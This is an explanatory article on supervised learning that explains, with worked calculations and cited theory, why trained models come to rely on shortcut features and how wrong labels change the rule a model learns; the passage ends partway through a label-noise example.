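# Supervised learning from labelled examples: how features and labels shape what a model learns

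## Inputs, labels and the function a model learns

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm fits a model to examples that come with answers. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, an email or a patient's record, with a label, such as "cow", "spam" or "pneumonia". After training, the model should give good answers for inputs that were not among the examples. Image classifiers and spam filters work this way. Language models do too, in a sense. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that predicting the next word is also classification, with every word in the vocabulary as a possible class.

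The people who build a model usually want it to learn a particular relationship between input and answer, called the intended function. A cow detector, for example, should respond to cows. But the training algorithm uses only pairs of inputs and labels, and if most of the cows in the photographs stand on grass, a model that responds to grass will also do well. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected many such cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, including image models that recognise a cow in a pasture but miss one on a beach.

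### How training works

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Logistic regression is one of the simplest, and the textbook's running example is a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The program works from features, which are properties of the input that the model can compute. In this example, the features are the numbers of approving and disapproving words in a review. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and turns the total *z* into the probability that the review is positive with the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A total of 0 gives a probability of one half. The total is the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative".

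Training also needs a number for how wrong the model is. That number is the loss, and the usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. If *y* is the label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and *q* is the predicted probability of a positive, then

loss = −[*y* ln *q* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *q*)].

If the model gives a review a 0.70 probability of being positive, the loss is 0.36 when the label is "positive" and 1.2 when it is "negative".

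Gradient descent then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For logistic regression, the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is (*q* − *y*) × *x*, the prediction error times the value of the feature, and the weight moves against that slope. Jurafsky and Martin work through one step for a review labelled positive that contains three approving words and two disapproving ones. All the weights start at zero, so the model gives a probability of 0.5. The error is therefore −0.5, and the slopes are −1.5, −1.0 and (for the bias) −0.5. With a step size (learning rate) of 0.1, the weights move to 0.15 and 0.10 and the bias to 0.05. The model now gives the same review a probability of 0.67.

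The weight on *disapproving* words also went up, because those words appeared in a review with a positive label and the update raises the weight on every feature present. Jurafsky and Martin expect that negative reviews full of such words will later push the weight below zero, but this correction depends on the training set containing those reviews. A feature that happens to accompany one label throughout the training set never gets corrected, whether or not it has anything to do with the task.

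Neural networks are trained on the same kind of loss with the same kind of step. The main difference here is that they learn their features from pixels or words rather than using ones people wrote down in advance, so the designers have no list of the properties a network might be using.

### Where the loss is lowest

Suppose a hundred reviews have identical features and 80 of them are labelled "positive". If the model outputs a probability *q* of "positive" for all of them, the average loss is −[0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*)]. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8/*q* = 0.2/(1 − *q*), so the loss is lowest at *q* = 0.8, where it averages 0.50 per review. At *q* = 0.99 the average rises to 0.93, because the loss on the other twenty reviews becomes very large.

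The same reasoning works for any proportion and any number of classes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) give the general theorem in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. For cross-entropy, which they call the logarithmic score, the expected loss is lowest only when the model's output equals the true distribution of the label given the input.

That result holds for almost every input *under the distribution that produced the training data*, and it does not constrain the model's answers to other kinds of input. It also applies to the best of all possible functions, given unlimited data. According to *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), ordinary training on small training sets falls far short of this guarantee. A particular model may also be unable to express the best function. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023)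 construct a simple case in which logistic regression reaches its lowest possible loss but still outputs badly wrong probabilities.

The loss depends on the recorded labels and the model's outputs for the inputs in the data, so even in the ideal case its formula does not include the designers' intention. That intention can affect what the model learns only through the designers' choice of examples, labels, model form and training procedure, including the loss.

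### Rules that the labels cannot tell apart

Two rules that give the same output on every training input have the same training loss, but they can disagree on any other input. Such pairs exist for any finite set of examples. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) make the stronger claim that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

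In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. This one learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing once position no longer matched the category. The network was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not have learned to rely on position. The designers could therefore have built their intention into the model without changing the data.

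A trained model is usually tested on examples held back at random from the same collection. This test can detect a model that has merely fitted its individual training examples, but it cannot distinguish shape from position, because all three rules pass. Distinguishing them requires a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on later.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-back data. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models scored alike on the standard test, but their results differed on tests designed to probe particular behaviours. They found this in image recognition,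 medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

### Core features and shortcuts

A core feature is part of the intended function and still predicts the label when people use the model. A shortcut feature, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but predicts it differently, or not at all, in use. Nobody can tell from the training set alone which features are shortcuts, because that also depends on the data the model is used on. For example, grass is a good cue for a model that will only process pictures of pastures.

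Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define a spurious feature as one that adds information about the label, beyond what the core feature gives, during training but not in deployment. This definition is clear, but it excludes the stars and moons example, where shape already determines the label and position adds no information. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, report that the field still has no unified formal definition. Some researchers define a shortcut by its failure under distribution shift, others by its lack of a causal link to the label, and others by its fragility under tiny deliberate changes to the input. Bell and Wang surveyed how machine-learning papers use the word "spurious" and found that it can also mean that a human would not use the cue, or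 that using it would cause social harm. One advantage of the distribution-shift definition is that researchers can test it by changing the data and measuring whether the feature still predicts the label.

A small calculation shows why a model can learn to rely on a shortcut even when nothing goes wrong in training. Suppose half of all examples are positive and half negative, and the model has two yes-or-no features. The core feature agrees with the label 85% of the time and the shortcut 95% of the time. The two features are independent given the label, so an error in one doesn't change the probability of an error in the other.

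Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best decision rule for such cues in 1982, and Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate it. The rule is a weighted vote, in which each cue's weight is the log-odds of its being right:

- core feature: ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73
- shortcut: ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94

With "yes" coded as +1 and "no" as −1, these weights also minimize the expected loss of logistic regression. The model can express the true conditional probability exactly, and gradient descent will approach it given enough data.

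The two cues agree on 81.5% of training examples, where the model assigns 99% probability to its answer. On the other 18.5%, the shortcut's weight of 2.94 exceeds the core feature's 1.73, so the model assigns 77% probability to the shortcut's answer. The core feature therefore changes the model's confidence but never its answer. Following the shortcut is the correct policy on these data because the shortcut is right in 77% of the disagreements.

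The model might then be applied to data in which the shortcut agrees with the label only half the time, while the core feature is as reliable as before.

| Model | Loss in training conditions | Accuracy in training conditions | Loss where the shortcut is uninformative | Accuracy where the shortcut is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 0.42 | 85% | 0.42 | 85% |
| Shortcut only | 0.20 | 95% | 1.52 | 50% |
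| Both, with the best weights | 0.14 | 95% | 1.00 | 50% |

A model that predicted 50% for every input would have a loss of 0.69. The predictor that is best in training conditions has a higher loss than that after the move, because it so often assigns high probability to the wrong label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes how models that rely too heavily on shortcuts can be accurate on average but no better than guessing where the correlation is absent or reversed.

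More data from the same source would not help, because it would only bring the weights closer to 1.73 and 2.94. A developer who dropped the shortcut would lose ten percentage points of accuracy on the standard test, and would probably put it back. If the shortcut agreed with the label less than 85% of the time in the training data, the model would instead follow the core feature whenever the two disagreed.

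The weakness is also visible in the training data if you know how to split it. The majority group is the 95% of examples on which the shortcut gives the right label, and the minority group is the other 5%. The predictor with the best average accuracy gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The core feature alone scores 85% on both groups. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sets out this contrast formally. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), lowers the average loss, which can be low even when the model does very badly on the worst group.

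D'Amour and colleagues treat cases like this one as structural failures, separate from underspecification, because the predictor with the lowest loss must use the shortcut. Their real example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous, possibly using information that was not in the photograph, so the ink could predict the label better than the lesion's appearance could. In the stars and moons example, by contrast, shape alone would have brought the loss to its minimum, so the network's preference for position needs some other explanation.

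### Three ways to miss the intended function

The labels in the worked example are all correct, but the model fails to learn the intended function because of an unintended cue. Training can also fail in this way when labels are wrong, or when they correctly record something other than what the designers meant.

Label noise occurs when the recorded label differs from the correct one, for example because an annotator clicked the wrong box or mistook a blurred calf for a deer. Predicting the conditional probability of the *recorded* label minimizes the loss, so the model fits these errors too. If one label in ten flips at random between two classes, the best prediction for an unmistakable cow is a 0.9 probability of "cow" instead of 1, and "cow" is still the more likely class. But if annotators mislabel most calves as deer, the best prediction for a calf is "deer".

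A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for the one the designers care about. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions to pick out strong candidates. It favoured men, and removing applicants' names would not have fixed this, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. They present this as shortcut learning, but it may be better to see it as a proxy label, because the labels recorded whom people had chosen. If those people favoured men, then gender did predict the label and would continue to do so as long as the same people made the decisions. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) cites a warning from Jacobs and Wallach that machine-learning researchers can "collapse the distinctions between constructs and their operationalizations". In the hiring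 case, the construct is being a strong candidate, and the operationalization is having passed an earlier selection.

Each of these problems needs a different check. Testing the model on photographs of cows on beaches will show whether it relies on grass, and a second look at the calf will show that its label is wrong. Both checks can miss the problem with a proxy label. More hiring decisions from the same managers would agree with the model, and an auditor who compared the labels with the company's records would find them accurate. Finding the problem requires measuring the outcome of interest directly, for instance how well the people who were hired did their jobs. A single dataset can have all of these problems.

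Researchers have studied these failures in several ways, none of which settles much alone. Mathematical theory can prove which features training picks up and when, but only for models simple enough to analyse. Experiments with planted cues or deliberately corrupted labels establish cause and effect in real networks, but the experimenter decides how strong the cue is and how many labels are wrong. Audits of existing datasets, and studies of the annotators who labelled them, give a better idea of how common such cues and errors are in practice, but they don't show what a model learned from the labels. Field studies, many of them in medicine, document models failing in use, usually with several possible causes that are hard to separate. Other researchers train language models on example answers or on people's preferences between answers, where the "label" can be a whole paragraph or a choice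 between two. Trials of remedies also provide evidence about causes, because if a method removes a model's reliance on a cue and the model still fails, the cue was not the only problem.

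## Theory: why training favours some features over others

In the worked example, the shortcut was right more often than the core feature, so the model with the lowest loss had to rely on it. In many tasks, the shortcut has no such advantage. A person's hair determines whether a photograph should be labelled "blond", and the bird determines whether it should be labelled "waterbird", whatever the background. When the core feature predicts the label perfectly, a model can bring its loss as close to zero as you like without the shortcut. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls such problems perception tasks. Models trained on them still pick up shortcuts, and can do worse than chance when the shortcut's relation to the label changes.

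Tanaka and colleagues require a spurious feature to add information, which rules out these tasks, as it did the stars and moons. *Salient ImageNet* (2021), a study of the visual cues that image classifiers use, formally requires nearly the opposite, that the spurious feature be independent of the label given the core feature. If it is, the statistics of the data can't explain the shortcut by themselves. Something in the training procedure has to favour one well-fitting rule over another, and theorists have proposed several mechanisms.

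### The largest margin

If the label *y* is +1 or −1 and *f*(*x*) is the model's output before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability, the margin of an example is *y* × *f*(*x*). The margin is positive when the model is right, and the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). If some set of weights in a linear model gives every training example a positive margin, doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss. So no finite weights minimise the loss, and gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights.

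Their direction does settle down. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that it approaches the direction of the max-margin solution, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. (The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.)

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) begins with a task where the max-margin rule ignores the shortcut. The core feature equals the label, and the shortcut is +1 or −1 and usually agrees with the label. If the weights are *c* for the core feature and *s* for the shortcut, the margin is *c* + *s* on majority examples, where the shortcut agrees with the label, and *c* − *s* on minority examples, where it disagrees. Both margins must be at least 1, and the shortest weight vector that satisfies this is *c* = 1, *s* = 0. The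 shortcut gets no weight even if it agrees with the label 99% of the time, because the solution depends on which kinds of example exist and not on how many there are of each.

Real examples vary more than this. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to images of handwritten digits, the weight vector had to get longer as they added examples. They don't explain this growth, though they suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder cases. If the growth holds, using a shortcut can make the weight vector shorter. Suppose that a rule using only core features needs length 5 to give every example a margin of 1, but that another core-only rule, of length 1, gives the few minority examples a margin of 1 and majority examples a margin of at least 0. Doubling this shorter rule and adding the shortcut with a weight of 1 gives minority examples a margin of at least 2 − 1 = 1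 and majority examples at least 0 + 1 = 1. The combined length is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2, which is less than 5, so the rule using only core features cannot be the max-margin solution.

Their theorem bounds the shortcut's weight in terms of *r*, the length needed for the minority alone divided by the length needed for everything:

1 − 2√*r* ≤ *s* ≤ 1/*r* − 1.

If *r* is 0.04, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers the margin of a majority example by at least 1.2, so an example that had a margin of 1 is misclassified. As the correlation weakens, the minority grows and *r* approaches 1, so the upper bound on the weight approaches zero.

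Puli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the core feature is hard to use. In their setup, the core feature is a single coordinate equal to the label. The shortcut takes the values ±10 instead of ±1, so it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the margin. Another 298 coordinates are random noise. They trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label about 90% of the time, then tested it on data where the shortcut agreed 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes over the training data, the model fitted every training example, with a loss around 10⁻⁹, but classified fewer than 40% of the test examples correctly. It was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it disagreed.

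The model follows the shortcut but fits the minority training examples by memorising them. Each example has its own pattern of noise, so a weight vector built from the minority's patterns raises those examples' margins a lot and barely affects the rest. Combining the shortcut with memorisation can take a shorter weight vector than using the core feature. Suppose that 10 of 2,000 examples are in the minority and that there are 1,000 noise coordinates. A shortcut weight of 0.3 adds 3 to every majority margin and takes 3 off every minority margin. Noise weights with a total length of 0.52 add about 5.2 to each minority margin and shift the majority margins at random, rarely by more than 2. Typically every example then has a margin of at least 1 with a weight vector of length 0.6, whereas the core feature alone would need length 1.

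Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the training set is large enough, the minority makes up less than a tenth of it, there are enough noise coordinates and the shortcut's scale is large enough. Accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. This can happen even in a model with fewer weights than training examples, although other theorists had pointed to an excess of parameters as a cause. They also prove that if such a model gives every example exactly the same margin, it uses only the core feature.

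### A correction that takes too long

Training approaches the max-margin solution only if it continues indefinitely, and real training stops before then. Nagarajan and colleagues show that this gap matters even in the two-feature task where the max-margin rule ignores the shortcut.

At the first step all examples have the same loss, so each weight moves in proportion to the average of the label times the feature. That average is 1 for the core feature, which always agrees with the label, and 2*p* − 1 for the shortcut, which agrees in a fraction *p* of examples. When *p* is 0.95, the shortcut's average is 0.9, so it gains weight almost as fast as the core feature. Later steps have to undo this, but by then the model fits the examples fairly well, so the slopes of the loss are small.

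The calculation is simplest with the exponential loss, e^(−margin), which behaves much like cross-entropy on well-fitted examples. The shortcut's contribution to the margin stops growing when the gradients from the majority and minority examples cancel, which happens at ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), or about 1.5 when *p* is 0.95. The core feature's contribution keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time *t*, so the ratio of shortcut to core feature shrinks like 1/ln *t*. Nagarajan and colleagues prove this for a class of linear tasks and show that the ratio shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger. Halving the ratio reached after a thousand units of training time takes about a million units in total.

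They checked separately that this effect occurs in neural networks. They built a dataset with equal numbers of images that fit a shortcut and images that contradict it, then copied the images that fit until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying examples doesn't change the max-margin solution, so by the margin argument, it should have no effect. But networks trained on the copied data relied more on the shortcut, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs.

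### Gradient starvation

The small slopes also cause an effect called gradient starvation. Each example changes the weights in proportion to the size of its prediction error, which starts at 0.5. Once the example's margin reaches 5, the error is 0.007, so the example has almost no further effect on the weights. If a fast-growing feature brings most examples to that margin, they provide little gradient for learning anything else.

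The name "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it described how frequent features within a class slowed the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the idea with a small demonstration, in which a curved boundary separates two classes of points in a plane. Shifting the points slightly made it possible for a straight line to just separate the classes, with a gap of 0.1. A network with 500 hidden units then learned to use only the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one, although the boundary it learned passed very close to the points. Longer training, several standard regularisation methods and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

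The formal version treats a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. Each feature has a strength, and one feature starves another if increasing its strength reduces the trained network's response to the other. The theorem states that this happens in a two-class problem with two weakly coupled features, when the first is stronger than the second. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the proof compares end states and does not explicitly show the gradients diminishing during training, as the name "gradient starvation" suggests they do.

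Starvation is also not always harmful. If the dominant feature keeps predicting the label in use, ignoring the weaker ones may prevent overfitting.

### Simple features and the neural tangent kernel

Starvation gives an advantage to whichever feature the network learns first. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks first learn differences between class averages, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and later more complicated statistics. This tendency is called simplicity bias. The paper also raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that frequent patterns in the available data tend to be simple.

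One way to make "learned first" precise is the neural tangent kernel. Suppose a training step changes the weights to correct the output for one photograph. The same step also changes the output for every other photograph, and the kernel measures by how much. For inputs *a* and *b* it is

*K*(*a*, *b*) = ∇*f*(*a*) · ∇*f*(*b*),

where ∇*f*(*a*) lists how sensitive the output for *a* is to each weight. In an infinitely wide network the kernel stays constant during training, which makes the mathematics tractable. An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the data that the kernel only rescales, and the scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. You can write the labels as a sum of such patterns. With squared-error loss the network learns each pattern independently, and the remaining error in it after time *t* is proportional to e^(−ηλ*t*), where η is the learning rate. If one pattern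 has an eigenvalue of 10 and another an eigenvalue of 1, then by the time the error in the first has fallen to 1%, the error in the second is still 63%.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) work out where shortcuts fall in this ordering by analysing a linear network on clustered data in which most examples carry the shortcut. Directions that point towards heavily populated clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and equally far from the origin, a cluster with 45% of the examples adds nine times as much to its eigenvalue as a cluster with 5%.

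They also calculate the weights after training, because a head start would matter little if the network caught up later. If every cluster has its centre at distance 1 and variance *v*, a cluster holding a fraction π of the data gets a weight of size π/(*v* + π). When *v* = 0.1, the large cluster gets 0.82 and the small one 0.33. When *v* = 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.98. The lasting imbalance therefore depends on the variance within clusters as well as on their sizes.

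Lim and colleagues use this result to argue against the view that the max-margin tendency is the main cause of shortcut learning. Strongly penalising large outputs keeps margins from growing, but a linear network trained this way reaches the same decision boundary as one trained with squared-error loss, and that boundary still favours the large clusters. Puli and colleagues' proof that equal margins eliminate the shortcut uses a different model of the data, in which the core coordinate is exactly the label, so equal margins are possible. In Lim and colleagues' model, the examples in each cluster are scattered, so no linear rule can give them all the same margin, and the remaining errors count for more in large clusters because those contain more examples.

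Lim and colleagues tested the account on a ResNet-18, a standard image network, using photographs of birds and of faces. They measured how well different labelings of the images lined up with the top eigenfunctions of the network's kernel. Labels based on the shortcut lined up better than the true labels did. However, the researchers had constructed the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own test predictions, so the comparison shows that those predictions match the kernel, not that the theory can predict a shortcut in advance. They also note that distance from the origin raises a cluster's eigenvalue but can lower its final weight, so how quickly the network learns a cluster is not a reliable guide to the cluster's later influence.

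Another account defines simplicity by length of description rather than speed. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats the network as if it were choosing the shortest message from which someone could recover the training labels. The message contains a description of the rule, whose length is fixed, and corrections to the rule's predictions, whose length grows with the number of examples. Suppose a shortcut rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.2 bits per example to correct, while a perfect core rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs no corrections. The shortcut gives the shorter message up to 900/0.2 = 4,500 examples, and the core rule does after that.

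So more data may help when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, whereas in the worked example it only brought the model closer to the shortcut. Marty and colleagues also predict that less data can help when the most predictive rule relies on a complicated cue specific to the training conditions, because a small dataset can keep the model from finding that rule. They report that networks trained on coloured digits switched features in the predicted order. The theory assumes that other networks also behave like ideal compressors.

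### A proof for a shortcut and an XOR label

Most of these proofs assume that the features are fixed in advance or that the model is linear. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, instead analyses a small nonlinear network as it learns its features.

Each input is a list of *d* values, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, so it is positive if they differ and negative if they match. Neither value alone helps predict the label, which is positive half the time whatever that value is. The third value is the shortcut, which agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of the examples (here λ is the size of the minority, not an eigenvalue). The other values are random. There is no label noise, so the core feature, the XOR, always predicts the label correctly.

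The network has two layers. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces negative results with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an output weight and averages the products. Four units are enough to compute XOR exactly. Both layers start with small random weights and learn by stochastic gradient descent, where each step follows the average slope over a new random batch of examples.

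Training goes through three phases.

- **Phase Ia** is very short. In each unit, the weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight. From then on, every unit that responds to the shortcut pushes the answer in the shortcut's direction.
- **Phase Ib** is a period of exponential growth. The weight on the shortcut increases at each step roughly in proportion to its size. The weights on the XOR feature can grow in the same way, and nothing is suppressing them yet, but the shortcut gets an initial push that is larger by a factor of about √*d*, ignoring logarithms. With 10,000 inputs that factor is 100. By the end of this phase the network's answer is simply the third value, on almost every input.
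- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. Majority examples all have a margin close to some positive number *m*, and minority examples have a margin close to −*m*. As *m* grows, the errors on the majority become tiny and the shortcut's growth slows. Growth of the XOR weights falls off exponentially with *m*, which is gradient starvation, this time followed step by step. The minority examples still have large errors, but they are too rare to build up the XOR weights in the time available.

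According to the theorem, after about log(*d*)/η steps, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority as *d* grows. Without the shortcut, a network of this kind would learn XOR in that many steps. For moderately small starting weights, the proof covers slightly fewer steps. For Phase II only, LaBonte and Muthukumar need to assume that λ shrinks faster than 1/log *d*, so the minority becomes a vanishing share of the data as *d* grows. The theorem describes the network at a particular time and does not rule out that it would learn XOR later.

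If λ stays constant, the outcome is probably different. In Phase II the majority pulls the shortcut weight up with a force of (1 − λ)/(1 + e^*m*), and the minority pulls it down with a force of λ/(1 + e^(−*m*)). The forces balance when *m* = ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 for a minority of 10%. This is the log-odds of the shortcut being right, the same weight it received in the voting example. When the minority vanishes, the balance point keeps rising ahead of the shortcut weight, but when λ is constant the weight can overshoot it and start to shrink, and the suppression of XOR weakens.

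LaBonte and Muthukumar saw this in simulations with 100 inputs, ten units and batches of 5,000. When the minority was large enough, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several units learned XOR around step 500. The network split into some units for XOR and others for the shortcut. With a larger minority, more units learned XOR, and the networks eventually classified both majority and minority examples perfectly. The shortcut units remained, so the network had learned the core feature without losing the shortcut.

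They also prove a lemma that, in an idealised single unit, the XOR weight always eventually overtakes the shortcut weight. According to its formula, if the XOR weight starts at 0.01, cutting the minority from 10% to 1% makes this take nearly five times as long. The lemma leaves out interactions between units, and the authors consider the evidence for the constant case preliminary. Some methods for preventing shortcuts assume that networks learn the shortcut first, while others assume that they learn both features. These results give each assumption some support.

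### How far the proofs reach

Together these proofs show that ordinary training may not use the core feature, even when that feature predicts the label perfectly and the labels are correct. They also identify conditions that are enough to make a model rely on a shortcut, including a small minority, a shortcut feature with a large scale, and a label that no single input predicts. These results hold for particular models, and nobody has shown that the conditions cause most failures in practice.

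The XOR proof covers a two-layer network with yes-or-no inputs, one shortcut feature and one core feature, trained on new examples at every step. Real networks are deeper, usually train on each example many times and can use many different cues. Extra depth might strengthen the bias towards shortcuts. In experiments, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that this bias was stronger in nonlinear models than in linear ones, and stronger still in deeper models.

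Results also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) proves that on one artificial dataset, a two-layer network learns a simple linear rule under gradient descent, but a nonlinear rule closer to the best possible one under Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. In the paper's experiments, Adam also made networks less sensitive to spurious features. Losing the simplicity bias might not always help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines an optimiser related to spectral gradient descent, which, unlike gradient descent, does not learn the strongest components of the data first. The paper cites a suggestion that learning faster in this way may come with more reliance on spurious features.

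Theories disagree about the effect of random batches. Li and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to argue that gradient descent on the whole dataset favours the shortcut, while small random batches favour the core feature. But LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the shortcut dominates with random batches. The two theories start from different assumptions. Li and colleagues suppose that separate groups of units for the core feature and the shortcut exist early in training, but in the XOR simulations such groups emerged only when the minority was large enough. If this holds generally, Li and colleagues' result may not apply to the cases where the shortcut is strongest.

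It is also hard to tell from a network's answers whether it failed to learn the core feature or learned it but gave it too little weight. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits a task in which each input joins a simple image to a more complex one. Earlier experimenters found that networks' predictions depended entirely on the simple image, but analysis of the strongest components of the weights suggests that the networks had learned the complex image too.

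## Theory: how wrong labels change what is learned

The proofs about shortcuts mostly assume correct labels and concern which of several well-fitting rules training finds. Wrong labels can change which rule has the lowest loss. The damage depends on the number of errors, but more on which examples are mislabelled.

### Random flips between two classes

Take an input whose true probability of being positive is *p*. For a clear photograph *p* is 0 or 1, but it lies in between when the input leaves the answer open, as a blurred scan might. Suppose annotators record a fraction *a* of positives as negative and a fraction *b* of negatives as positive, whatever the input looks like. A recorded positive is then either a true positive whose label survived or a true negative whose label flipped, so the probability that the recorded label is positive is

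*p*′ = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* + *b*.

The model with the lowest cross-entropy outputs *p*′ and calls the input positive when *p*′ is above one half. If the two rates are equal,

*p*′ − ½ = (1 − 2*a*)(*p* − ½).

When *a* is below one half, the two differences have the same sign, so the model makes the same decisions as it would with clean labels, but with less confidence. With 20% of labels flipped, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74.

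Unequal rates move the threshold. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, show that the best rule for the recorded labels calls an input positive only if

*p* > (½ − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*).

Suppose doctors miss 40% of the cases of a disease but never record it in a healthy patient. Then *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0 and the threshold is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The model would classify a patient with an 80% chance of disease as healthy. If the doctors missed 60% of cases, the threshold would be 1.25 and the model would never predict the disease.

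A threshold of 0.83 does no harm if every true probability is 0 or 1. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Label Noise*. When each input has one certain answer, label errors leave the best rule unchanged if and only if the correct label remains the most likely one for every input. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the other nine, almost 90% of the labels can be wrong without changing the best rule. When an input doesn't determine its label, only evenly spread errors leave the best rule unchanged whatever the true probabilities are.

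### Finite data and simple models

These results describe the ideal predictor, which has unlimited data and can output any probability for any input. With limited data, even flips that would not harm the ideal predictor make a good rule harder to find. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out Angluin and Laird's classic 1988 analysis. If a rule has true error *R* and a fraction *a* of labels flip at random, the rule disagrees with a fraction *a* + (1 − 2*a*)*R* of the recorded labels. Better rules still disagree less, but the gaps shrink. At a flip rate of 40%, rules with true errors of 5% and 10% disagree with 41% and 42% of the labels. The number of examples that guarantees a good choice grows as 1/(1 − 2*a*)², so it is about 1.6 times the noise-free number at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%.

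That guarantee applies to a learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Finding that rule can take too much computation, so people usually minimise a convex loss such as cross-entropy instead. A convex loss curves upwards, so gradient descent on a linear model cannot get stuck in a local minimum. But when a simple model is trained this way, randomly flipped labels can severely reduce its accuracy.

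Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, consider convex losses that fall towards zero as the margin grows. For any such loss and any flip rate between zero and one half, they construct a dataset that a linear rule classifies perfectly. Minimising the loss on the flipped labels nevertheless gives a linear rule that is wrong on half of the examples. The dataset has two features and four examples, all of them truly positive:

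- one at (1, 0);
- two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number;
- one at (γ, 5γ).

The first feature is positive in all four examples, so a rule that uses only that feature is always right. If we flip 10% of the labels, set γ to 0.01 and fit logistic regression without a bias, the loss is lowest at weights of about 2.3 and 18.8. The two examples at (γ, −γ) then get a score of 0.01 × (2.3 − 18.8) ≈ −0.16, so the model classifies them as negative.

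The example at (1, 0) causes the problem by keeping the first weight small. One in ten of its copies has a negative label, and the loss on those copies would be very large if the first weight grew, so that weight stays close to ln 9 ≈ 2.2. It therefore adds only about 0.02 to the scores of the other three examples. The model can lower its loss on them only through the second weight, and raising that weight reduces the loss on the example at (γ, 5γ) more than it increases the loss on the two at (γ, −γ).

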